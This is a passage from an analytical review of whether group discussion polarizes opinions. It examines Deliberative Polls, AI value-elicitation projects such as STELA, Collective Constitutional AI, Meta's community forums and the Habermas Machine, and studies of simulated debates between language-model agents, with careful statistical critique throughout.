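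The researchers also followed the people with the strongest views. Republicans who had answered 10 on refugees averaged 6.49 after the event. Regression to the mean would account for part of that fall, so the fair comparison is with control members who also started at 10. The control group's overall average is not enough, because it can stay the same while its most extreme members move toward the middle and others move away from it.

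The changes may not have lasted. A teaching page from the educational site PolicyEd (2022) describes participants as more likely to moderate their views in the short run, and includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". The question is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Karlsruhe and Lyon money experiments, where much of a group's influence faded once people left it.

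### Rooms with and without conservatives

Shaping Our Future, a student event in May 2021, is the closest these polls come to like-minded groups. It had 617 participants aged 18 to 29, and Khan and Siu, in *How College Students Can Depolarize*, analysed the 541 who were attending or had attended college. Of these, 61% were Democrats and 7% were Republicans. Participants discussed voting reform on one day and climate and economic policy on another, with about an hour and a half in small groups and the same again with experts. The platform kept arguments for and against each proposal on screen during discussion.

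Average support for seven of the twelve proposals moved toward the middle of the scale, which on these questions meant becoming less liberal. Three of these shifts, on a regional minimum wage, a $15 minimum wage and electing the president by national popular vote, were statistically significant. Support for three other voting proposals, including ranked-choice voting, became more extreme. If group polarization always occurred in politically lopsided populations, support for all twelve should have become more extreme, so the event is a counterexample to the strongest version of Sunstein's claim. It is weaker evidence that discussion moderates people, because seven out of twelve is close to an even split and there was no control group to show how much opinions would have changed without the event.

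Khan and Siu also report that 91% of participants moderated on at least one proposal, but that figure could easily arise by chance. With twelve proposals, if each answer had only an independent 18% chance of drifting toward the middle, about 91% of people would moderate on at least one (1 − 0.82¹² ≈ 0.91).

The more relevant comparison is between liberal-only and diverse rooms. The researchers called a room liberal-only if no member placed themselves on the conservative side of a liberal-to-conservative scale, and diverse if at least one did. People in the diverse rooms were more likely to moderate their opinions. But even in the liberal-only rooms, opinions became more extreme on only some proposals, and those on economic proposals tended to stay the same or moderate. Members of the liberal-only rooms also became less hostile to the Republican Party. On a 100-point scale, their hostility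 fell by 2.9 points using the first day's room assignments and 4.1 using the second day's, compared with 4.3 for all Democrats.

The researchers sorted the rooms into two kinds only afterwards. The platform assigns people to rooms at random, so chance played a large part in which rooms contained a conservative, and the comparison is better than if students had chosen their own groups. But a larger room is more likely to include a conservative, so room size could explain some of the difference. The averages for diverse rooms also include the conservatives' own answers, so a fairer test would compare only the liberals in each kind of room.

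Liberal-only rooms were not necessarily like-minded, either. Two liberals can disagree about giving every adult $1,000 a month, and many students had probably never considered ranked-choice voting. To find out whether like-mindedness matters, the researchers would have to sort rooms by their members' initial ratings of each proposal.

The political makeup of the groups may have had little to do with the move away from costly economic proposals. Fishkin and colleagues had seen several progressive economic proposals lose support among Democrats in Dallas, where the groups were politically mixed. If the briefings for both events included the same arguments about cost, those arguments could have lowered support in both places. As with the jury awards, the direction of movement might then depend mainly on which side has the more persuasive case.

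### What people heard in the room

The student event also produced transcripts, which Goyal and colleagues matched to the surveys for eight of the proposals. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements on support for the proposal (0 for opposition, 1 for neutral, 2 for support), quality of justification and novelty. They then tested whether the average support voiced in a room predicted how its members' opinions changed, controlling for the room's initial opinion and the proposal.

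A one-point increase in voiced support went with a shift of 1.60 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. If statements in one room were neutral on average and those in another were halfway between neutral and supportive, opinion in the second room would shift about 0.8 points further in favour. This is what one would expect if people follow the balance of opinion around them, which in a like-minded room is lopsided from the start.

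But voiced support might result from changed opinions rather than cause them. Someone persuaded by the briefing will speak in favour of the proposal and then rate it higher, whatever the rest of the room thinks. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only people who had said nothing about the proposal, about 28% of a typical room. Among them, a one-point increase in voiced support still predicted a shift of 1.19 points. Their own speech can't have produced this relationship, and random assignment makes it unlikely that persuadable people were concentrated in supportive rooms.

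However, the silent members are not a random sample of participants. A person who comes to agree with the group may see no need to speak, while one who remains unconvinced raises an objection and so no longer counts as silent. That would make silent members look more easily influenced than they were. The researchers accept that their analysis cannot establish cause, but the result for silent members is the most direct evidence in these polls that the opinions people happen to hear affect the answers they give.

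Whether this influence is a distortion depends on how it works. Voiced support was associated with larger shifts when speakers justified it well, which the researchers take as a sign that people responded to reasons. But they measured justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid story about a relative could score highly. Someone swayed by such a story has responded to more than social pressure but has not necessarily weighed the evidence.

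The novelty of an argument made no detectable difference, although persuasive arguments theory predicts that it should. The test is not decisive, because an argument that a language model rates as commonplace may still be new to a 19-year-old who has never thought about a wealth tax. Stance was also hard to judge. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements for support or opposition, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them, although the model's ratings matched their consensus at least as well as individual students' ratings did.

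### Eighty studies of discussion

Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 studies, published from 1966 to 2022, of discussions ranging from short classroom sessions to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Goyal and colleagues describe the results as split roughly evenly between increases and decreases in polarization. The review's main finding is that discussions set up as theorists of deliberative democracy recommend generally reduced polarization, while other discussions more often increased it.

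This fits the contrast between Colorado, where unguided groups became more extreme, and the Deliberative Polls. But the two types of study differ in many ways at once. Psychologists studying group polarization tend to bring together people who agree and let them talk, while political scientists trying to improve democracy tend to recruit a mixture of people and provide facilitators. Different results could therefore come from the facilitator, the mixture, the topic or the measure. The measures can differ because the review counts both hostility between groups and distance between opinions as polarization.

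The effect of group composition is especially hard to separate from that of other design features. Just over half of the studies used deliberately varied groups, about 14% used only homogeneous ones, and another 21% used both, usually to compare them. Only roughly 28 studies therefore included homogeneous groups, and in some of these the members may have shared a background instead of an opinion. According to the review, few studies measured the quality of the discussion, and most relied on the assumption that a well-designed event would produce deliberation. The finding is therefore better evidence about event designs than about whether participants weighed reasons.

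The review should not count as independent confirmation of the polls, because its *Supplemental material* lists America in One Room among the 80 studies. The people who run Deliberative Polls also produced much of the evidence for them. Fishkin, who holds the trademark, co-wrote the 21-poll analysis and the Dallas study. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that organises the polls, co-wrote the Dallas and student papers. Their involvement is a reason to want replications by outsiders, but it does not justify dismissing results that include control groups.

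### How far the results transfer

Random assignment represents the public well but produces almost no like-minded groups on contested questions. If 60% of people support a proposal, the chance that a random group of 15 contains only supporters is about 1 in 2,000 (0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.0005). Even at 90% support, the chance is only about 1 in 5. Most of the 2,601 combinations that Luskin and colleagues analysed must therefore have included people on both sides, even when the group's average leaned clearly one way. A panel that a developer recruits because its members share a view will have no such dissenters to answer back.

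The polls could provide better evidence about composition than these averages do. Researchers could sort the combinations by the number of dissenters in each group and check whether P rises as that number falls toward zero. They would need to compare groups with the same initial average and use a control group to remove drift.

It is also unclear which part of a Deliberative Poll changes people's opinions, because the final survey measures the combined effect of the briefing, the small groups and the experts. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier polls separated these parts, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that reading a briefing is a poor substitute for the event, but it does not show whether discussion adds to the briefing by making people think about it or by exposing them to one another's opinions.

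Randomly assigning groups to different formats could separate these effects. Some groups would receive the briefing and talk, some would talk without a briefing, and others would question experts without small-group discussion. Asking everyone the same questions after each stage would show when answers moved, although the extra surveys would add panel conditioning and need their own controls. Until organisers run such tests with like-minded groups, an AI project that uses small-group discussion but leaves out the opposing arguments, the experts or the mixture of participants cannot cite the polls' near-zero averages as support for its results.

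## What AI value-elicitation projects recorded

For Google DeepMind's STELA project, Bergman and colleagues had groups of people who shared an identity discuss chatbot replies, and collected private ratings before and after the discussion. They do not report how the ratings changed in the main text of their article.

### STELA's eight focus groups

The project recruited 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and 9 Latina, Latino or Latinx people. Each community had two 90-minute video sessions between December 2022 and March 2023, with a different set of four to six people in each.

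Experts on online abuse listed harmful themes for each community, and a language model then generated hundreds of conversations in which a user provoked a chatbot on those themes. The researchers chose six to ten for discussion in each session, leaving out any that were obviously harmless or very toxic. In one, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry meant they were "no longer considered underprivileged" and could not have a scholarship. Borderline cases like this show what people consider harmful, but people may also be unsure about them and so perhaps easier for a group to sway.

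Before the session, participants rated each reply on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons. During the session, a moderator asked them to explain their ratings and add any thoughts they had after hearing the others. After discussing each reply, they rated it again without seeing one another's answers, and nobody asked them to reach a consensus.

If everyone answered every question, six to nine dialogues per person would give between 264 and 396 pairs of ratings, enough to calculate polarization and homogenization for each session. Researchers could also compare dialogues on which a group initially agreed with those on which it was split, to see whether like-mindedness mattered when the group's members stayed the same. STELA had no survey-only control, so researchers could not separate the overall shift from drift, but this comparison would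 still be informative. Bergman and colleagues offer their data on request.

The 38 rules came from participants' comments, not from the ratings. Two of the researchers turned the comments into provisional rules. For example, a complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental. They kept a rule even if only one of them had noted it. They then merged similar rules from different sessions and asked outside experts to check the wording against what participants had said.

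Under this procedure, one person's remark could become a rule even if the rest of the group was indifferent to it, which protected minority concerns from being outvoted. But the rules could not include a concern that nobody raised, perhaps because the first speaker took the conversation elsewhere.

### Differences between the communities

Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules into categories and counted them for each community. A rule could count toward more than one category and more than one community.

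| Category | African American | Southeast Asian | Latina/o/x | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 |

The researchers describe distinct priorities: helpfulness and humility in the African American sessions, helpfulness in the Southeast Asian ones, impartiality in the Latina/o/x ones and consideration in the women's. But the table gives no statistical reason to think that the four communities' priorities differ. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures how far counts depart from a common pattern, is about 11. The expected value would be 21 if all four communities had the same priorities and the 99 entries fell into categories at random. The test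 is only rough, because shared rules appear in several columns and make the communities look more alike.

Two sessions per community are too few to separate what a community values from what happened to come up. Suppose all four communities had identical concerns, and a topic came up in half of all sessions, depending on who attended. Each community would have a 1 in 4 chance of missing it in both sessions. The chance that at least one community raised the topic and at least one did not would be

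1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.68

So identical communities would appear to differ on that topic in about two cases out of three. The number of sessions matters more here than the number of participants, because people in the same session influence one another.

The communities also discussed different material. The African American groups considered a dialogue about the digital divide, while the women considered one about the wage gap. The material also changed between a community's two sessions, because the researchers asked the first group which themes were missing and used the answers to choose dialogues for the second. A difference between communities could therefore come from their values, the dialogues or a talkative participant.

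The views that all four communities shared are better evidence. They wanted accurate information backed by reliable sources, and they objected to stereotypes and to chatbots making assumptions about users. A single persuasive speaker could not have produced the same views in separate sessions, although the same research team ran every session and wrote all the rules.

Bergman and colleagues also compared the STELA rules with those developers had written for three models. About 21% of STELA's entries concerned impartiality, compared with none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2 and about 4% for DeepMind's Sparrow. This may reflect a real difference in priorities between developers and marginalised communities. It may also reflect the discussion format, since people who have just spent an hour on dialogues about their own community are likely to ask for impartiality and unlikely to raise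 the long-term risks that appear in Claude's rules. The article does not establish whether a model trained on the STELA rules would do less harm.

### Voting on statements instead of talking

In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants used the online platform Polis and had no live discussion. Anthropic merged overlapping statements and trained a version of Claude on 75 principles. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* describes this version as experimental and closed to the public. The organisers had screened participants for familiarity with AI to avoid off-topic proposals, so the sample was less representative than it might seem.

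In this process, which the organisers describe as deliberative, people can vote on a statement without giving a reason or responding to anyone else's. They have no group to please and no confident speaker to defer to, which removes much of the social pressure of a workshop. They can still influence one another, since a proposal may contain an argument that later voters had not thought of. Each person votes only once on each statement, so there is no record of this influence.

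The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how the approach later became a tool that other groups could use. Members again propose and vote on principles. The software then sorts people into opinion groups by how they voted and keeps only principles with high support in every group. Suppose a community has two opinion groups, one with 70% of the members and the other with 30%. A principle supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one would be dropped, even though it has 69% support overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2).

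This rule protects a minority only if its members still disagree when they vote. If a community discusses a principle first and the dissenters then vote with the majority, whether because they were persuaded or because they want to avoid an argument, the software finds no dissenting group to protect. An organiser who combines this method with a workshop should therefore hold at least one vote before any discussion.

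Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences all completed the process. Those returning from prison wanted a chatbot to suggest seeking legal counsel before contacting a parole officer, because therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear. Outside experts might well have missed this, which is a good argument for consulting people who share an experience, even at some risk of polarization.

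For each question, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the group's constitution and revises it, without any change to its training. Members used the resulting chatbots very little. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks shared rules matter more for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a hospital's triage tool. If that is right, distorted rules would also matter more there, since patients could not override them with a prompt.

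OpenAI's 2025 survey about its Model Spec also involved no discussion among participants. Outsiders can compare the document before and after the resulting changes, so the survey's effect is easier to trace than the effect of a product team reading a report.

### The questions on which views moved most

Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, a Deliberative Poll, is the largest test so far of how discussion changes views about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 only took the surveys. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language. Goyal and colleagues later used the forum's data to show that discussion reordered people's ratings slightly more than answering twice without discussion did.

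The table shows proposals with some of the largest shifts. Each figure is the participants' average change on a 0-to-10 scale minus the change in their country's control group. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past chats without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past chats if the user knows and can view and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
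| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Draw on international views even if they conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |

The clearest effect was on privacy. In all four countries, participants became less supportive of chatbots using past conversations without telling people, and more supportive if users knew and could delete their history. These shifts were larger than most, but the forum did not account for all of the change. American participants' support for the secret use of past chats fell by 0.97, while the control group's fell by 0.37.

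Across all proposals, 30 of the 144 comparisons with a control group were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum changed some views, but it had no clear effect on views of most proposals.

The privacy result also shows how P can mislead. Brazil's average rating for using past chats secretly fell from 5.08 to 4.02. This counts as moderation (P = −0.106, with ratings rescaled to 0–1) because the average began just above neutral, even though it ended much further from neutral than it began. Germany's average fell by about the same amount, from 4.14 to 3.23, but this counts as polarization (P = +0.091) because it began below neutral.

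### Problems with the comparison

Some of the largest differences arose partly because the control group's views changed. German participants' support for relying on national organisations rose by only about 0.48, while the control group's fell by 0.53, which accounts for the rest of the 1.01 difference in the table. German participants' support for helping with relationships in secret hardly changed (−0.12), while the control group's fell by 0.57.

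The two German groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before any discussion, when chance would produce about two such differences. The organisers had assigned people at random, but about 40% of the Germans invited to the forum took part, compared with 81% of those assigned to the control group. This likely explains the differences, since people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only fill in a second survey. The other three countries had far fewer initial differences, so their results are more trustworthy.

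The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and the share rose in the other countries too. People who try a chatbot for the first time may change their minds about it without any influence from a group. The published comparison does not separate the effect of this experience from the effects of the briefing, the experts or the discussion.

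Views in different countries sometimes converged, although participants from different countries never met. Approval for drawing on international perspectives fell from 70.0% to 62.4% in Brazil and rose from 47.1% to 55.1% in Spain. A shared set of arguments could produce this convergence, because each population would hear points it had given too little weight. Pressure within the groups is a less natural explanation, since most Brazilians began in favour and pressure in a typical group there would have raised support.

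Small groups could still have polarised without affecting these national averages. In Brazil, 83.9% of participants initially favoured letting chatbots use a person's online activity, with that person's permission, to personalise conversations. If groups of nine were drawn at random, about one in five would contain only supporters (0.839⁹ ≈ 0.21). The mixed groups would make a good comparison for these like-minded ones, but Chang and colleagues report results by country, gender, age, education and chatbot use, not by how much a group agreed at the start.

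The organisers say that some participants became more confident in their original opinions after reasoning them through, and they regard this hardening as a benefit of the forum. They report no measure of confidence, so it is unclear how common the hardening was or whether it was stronger in groups that agreed. Organisers could easily ask participants about this. In a survey summarised in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 47% of people reported that talking to AI chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs.

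The share of people without a view fell sharply after the forum. Among Americans, it fell from 23.5% to 12.9% on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse other kinds of question. Among Germans, it fell from 19.2% to 5.3% on whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy answers. These people first formed an opinion at the forum rather than shifting an existing value, which makes the choice of briefing and fellow participants unusually important.

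### Later forums and a shared direction

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Another 1,033 people served as controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the forum as five independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately. Participants wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to ask before remembering things about users. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own without making this clear.

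Some views moved in opposite directions during the 2023 and 2024 forums. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI lost approval during the 2024 forum. In 2023, a nearly identical claim about chatbots had gained approval in all four countries, by as much as 10.6 points in Spain. The forums differed in their countries, materials and technology, so the contrast doesn't show that either result was a distortion, but it does show that people's views after deliberation can depend on which deliberation they took part in.

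The share of participants who believed that AI had a positive impact on their lives changed much more consistently. It rose after deliberation in all ten national samples that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists for 2023 to 2025, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. Group polarization could explain the rise in most countries, where a majority was already positive. It does not explain the rise among Americans in 2025, from 38.2% to 47.2%, because polarization would have lowered the share in a group where only a minority began with a positive view.

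The events therefore seem to move people towards a positive view, whichever way they lean at first. Participants may have learned about uses they found valuable, enjoyed trying the tools or come to like companies that asked for their opinion. The last possibility is worth testing because AI companies sponsored all these forums. The listed figures do not include the control groups, so part of the rise may be due to answering the question twice.

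These shifts are hard to trace into a product. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum guided features such as user notifications and informed the company's strategy on what chatbots may remember. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports support for personalisation and for agents suited to local cultures, but names no specific product change. An earlier forum on virtual reality had a more concrete result. Meta says it played a direct role in adding a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Without a published rule or dataset, outsiders can't check whether a company used participants' opinions from before the discussion, those from after it, or only the ones that suited its plans.

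### A machine that writes the group's statement

Another Google DeepMind team tried replacing conversation with a language model that mediates between participants. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. The model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, members judge the drafts and criticise the leading one, and the model revises it.

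The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and found them clearer and less biased. Their views also tended to converge. The researchers found that the wording of successful statements respected the majority's position while making room for dissenting views.

This convergence, like any other, could mean that people understood one another better or that some gave way. The procedure removes some of the usual pressures, because nobody can interrupt, dominate or look disappointed. But if one model writes the statements for every group, any slant in its wording pushes all the groups in the same direction, so it won't cancel out across groups as the influence of forceful speakers can.

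A statement might also win support because it is vague. The Collective Intelligence Project found that communities readily agree on principles such as "be fair" but have more trouble saying what a chatbot should do to follow them. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vagueness increases support. They treated a statement as ambiguous if people would disagree about what it permits in particular cases, and used language models to simulate those people. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to make supporters agree less strongly without winning over opponents.

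This is mildly reassuring about agreement on AI rules, but a popular rule can still be unclear. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed on how to apply it only 73% of the time. Researchers who only ask a group to rate a rule before and after discussion would miss any change in what its members think the rule means. They could detect such a change by asking members to apply the rule to a few specific cases both times.

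### Groups that reach a joint verdict

Some projects ask groups to judge a particular system rather than write general rules. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) asked 43 people to consider an Austrian algorithm for predicting whether job-seekers would find work. The employment agency had planned to use its scores when deciding what support to offer, but put the system on hold over privacy objections. Twelve participants worked alone and the rest formed eight groups of three to five. The groups consisted of experts in the field, people such a system might assess, or members of the public.

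Everyone could consult 36 short explanations of the algorithm, its data and its use before deciding whether the agency should deploy it. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the researchers' tasks. Groups used them to build a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against deployment. People working alone missed this exchange of arguments. So members of a group may hear more reasons but understand the system less well, and the extra reasons would not make up for that if the decision depended on a technical detail.

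The researchers recognise the risk of groupthink, in which people put harmony ahead of real argument. Comparing people who worked alone with people in groups can reveal differences in how they reason, but it can't identify who gave in to the group. For that, each group member would need to record a private decision before and after the discussion.

The Montréal street project that Mushkani reported in 2026 collected the first of these but not the second, so some of the 12 residents in its three focus groups may have agreed to a collective rating that they still thought was wrong. Mushkani treats the individual and collective ratings as different kinds of evidence and recommends recording remaining disagreements.

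The project used 120 images rated by 12 people to train a model that scored 45,000 street images across the city. The model predicts separate ratings for six self-identified groups, which is an average of two raters per group unless some people belonged to several. If one of those two had changed their ratings to fit in with the others, the change could have affected the model's predictions for thousands of streets, which are treated as the view of everyone who shares that person's identity.

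## Simulated discussions between language models

Some researchers have gone further than the Montréal street project and replaced the people in the discussion with language models. They give a model a *persona*, a description of someone such as a retiree who worries about energy bills, and have it exchange messages with copies of the model that play other people. Each copy is called an *agent*, and researchers can ask it for a private rating before and after the exchange.

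The main advantage of simulated discussions is that researchers can repeat them. The five people who rated the chatbot rule can discuss it for the first time only once, so nobody can tell whether their views shifted because of who was in the room or because of who happened to speak first. A researcher could run a simulated version of the same five a thousand times, then remove Eve and run it again. Simulation is also cheap. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running three experiments with 771 simulated groups costs about $980. But repeated simulations are informative about people only if the agents change their answers for similar reasons and by similar amounts.

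### Like-minded agents

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the French experiment in which students' attitudes to de Gaulle and to Americans grew stronger. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discussed a question until they agreed. Over 24 runs with different models and wordings, the average rating fell by 0.09. The standard deviation between runs was 0.56, which gives a standard error of about 0.11, so there was no clear movement in either direction.

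The researchers then added a sentence to every persona to represent a theory of polarization. Telling agents that they found new arguments easier to agree with raised the shift by 0.19, which could be due to chance. Telling them to prefer speaking their mind produced two and a half times as much discussion, but the final ratings were much the same.

Work on older models suggests why like-minded agents may fail to polarize. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had pairs of agents from the same American party discuss issues such as gun violence and climate change. The agents became more moderate, drifting toward the answers of a default agent told only that it was an American, even when that agent took no part. When the researchers retrained a model on answers written from a Republican viewpoint and reran debates between the parties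 with the same personas, the agents drifted toward the new default. Agents that share a model share its leanings, whatever their personas, so their moderation is poor evidence that like-minded people would moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast the agents' moderation with an experiment in England by Sara Hobolt and colleagues, in which groups of Labour or Conservative supporters polarized.

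Small changes to a group can affect whether its members become more extreme. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they debated alone. In Republican pairs, one agent typically abandoned its persona and argued the other side. When a neutral agent joined, Republican pairs became more extreme on illegal immigration, and Democratic pairs did so on guns and abortion. The prompts also included an instruction for partisan agents to try to influence the neutral one, which may explain the polarization.

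*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) produced polarization by controlling whose opinions each agent read. In each round, each of 100 ChatGPT agents read five others' opinions on questions such as whether AI should have human rights. A filter made agents more likely to see opinions that were on their side and more extreme than their own. On a scale from −2 to +2, an agent at +1 would initially read opinions averaging about 0.57 under the weaker filter and 1.05 under the stronger one, so the stronger filter removed the pull toward the middle. On AI rights, GPT-4 agents discussing in English all ended up with the same view under the weaker filter and split into two extremes under the stronger one. GPT-3.5 agents discussing in Japanese converged under both.

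### Drift without a discussion

Agents can also change their answers without hearing from other agents, so simulations need an equivalent of a survey-only control. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran each group of 25 agents twice, once with agents reading one another's arguments for ten rounds and once with each agent reading only its own writing. The groups began evenly divided on four political questions, and a separate model scored every answer from −1 to +1.

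| | Start | After ten rounds alone | After ten rounds in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | 0.573 | 0.324 | 0.113 |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

More than half of the fall in variance (0.249 of 0.460) would have happened without any discussion. By comparison, the median fall in variance among the human controls in Meta's 2022 forum was 6.8%. Part of the fall among solo agents may come from the prompts, because only the first-round prompts included instructions on how strongly agents should word their view. Nearly all of the solo fall came right after that round.

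Discussion itself still had a large effect. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a view ended up on the same side. In Vinokur and Burnstein's evenly divided groups of students, the two camps instead moved toward each other. Fadel and colleagues used small open models, so stronger models may behave differently.

Comparisons with human discussions also suggest that agents give in to their peers too easily. *DEBATE* (2025) compared agents with 2,788 people who had discussed issues in groups of four and given their opinions privately before and after. Without extra training, the agents came to agree with one another faster and more completely than the people did. Training them on the human discussions reduced the gap. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a reasoning task, agents followed their peers more closely than human group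 members did. A simulation with this bias would exaggerate homogenization.

### Who gives way depends on the format

However, models do not always give way, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*. They took the 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these dilemmas in pairs, without personas, and had to decide who was to blame.

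In one format, both models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and could then revise. GPT changed its verdict in 0.6% of dilemmas against Gemini and 3.1% against Claude, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

When the models took turns instead, GPT no longer appeared resistant to other models' verdicts. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round on 66% of dilemmas when they answered simultaneously, nearly 90% when GPT answered after reading Claude's verdict, and only about 40% when Claude answered after GPT. Across all the debates, each time another model gave a verdict earlier in the same round, the odds of GPT choosing that verdict were multiplied by 8.7, compared with 1.05 for Claude.

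GPT was the most independent of the three models when it had already committed to an answer and the most conformist when it had not, so a researcher who used only one format would have drawn a conclusion that the other format contradicts.

How often models revised their verdicts also depended on the instructions. The original prompt told them not to change their verdict just to reach consensus. When the researchers asked them to balance consensus against correctness, GPT's revision rate rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini. The researchers ran each experiment once, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact percentages matter less than how easily a new prompt changed them.

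The models' stated values also became more alike when they reached agreement. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's appeals to personal autonomy after changing their verdicts. They may have repeated these appeals without being persuaded to adopt GPT's values, since a model that switches sides for any reason has to justify its new verdict, and the other model's reasons are already in the conversation.

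### Predicting human experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared simulated groups with real ones. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had previously run three foreign-policy experiments with 771 groups of people, some made up of equals and others led by one member. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Zhu and colleagues re-created the groups with GPT-4o agents, gave them personas based on survey answers, and had them discuss the same scenarios before answering privately.

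In five of six comparisons, the experimental treatment moved simulated and human groups in the same direction. This agreement is useful for deciding which treatments to test on people, but it measures the effect of the scenario's wording, not of the discussion, so agents could match the direction of the human result while ignoring everything the others wrote.

In the transcripts the researchers examined closely, discussion seldom changed the agents' initial preferences. In one group, four agents wanted to save 200 people for certain, and the fifth preferred a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. After several rounds of argument, all five still held these positions. The researchers attribute this to stable personas, but the prompts told agents to "stay in character", so some of the stability came from that instruction. The researchers measured private answers only at the end, so they could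 not count how many agents had changed their minds. The result therefore does not suggest that human discussion leaves values intact.

The simulated groups also disagreed by the wrong amount in their final answers. The table gives the average variance within groups that had a leader, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Human groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe or a risky policy | 0.142 | 0.178 |
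| Judge whether another country acted with hostile intent | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Support or oppose a trade proposal | 0.042 | 0.012 |

Even when a simulation reproduces a shift caused by discussion, the cause may differ from the one in people. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of three agents shifted toward approving the sacrifice, much as people did in the human study of sacrificial dilemmas that Keshmirian also led. The explanation proposed for people, stress relief, does not obviously apply to a language model's answers.

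### Agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes using agents to represent particular people in policy discussions. Each agent interviews a person about a question of AI policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts the resulting policy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, suggest that this could let people contribute to far more discussions than they have time to attend.

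The researchers first tested the method with simulated people. When agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, they agreed at the earliest opportunity and the simulated people were easily satisfied, so the researchers switched to having agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another. In 5,947 of these discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also increased an agent's influence. Influence varied by underlying model too, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least. Replacing people with agents removes confident speakers from the discussion, but it can give an advantage to whoever has the better model or prompt.

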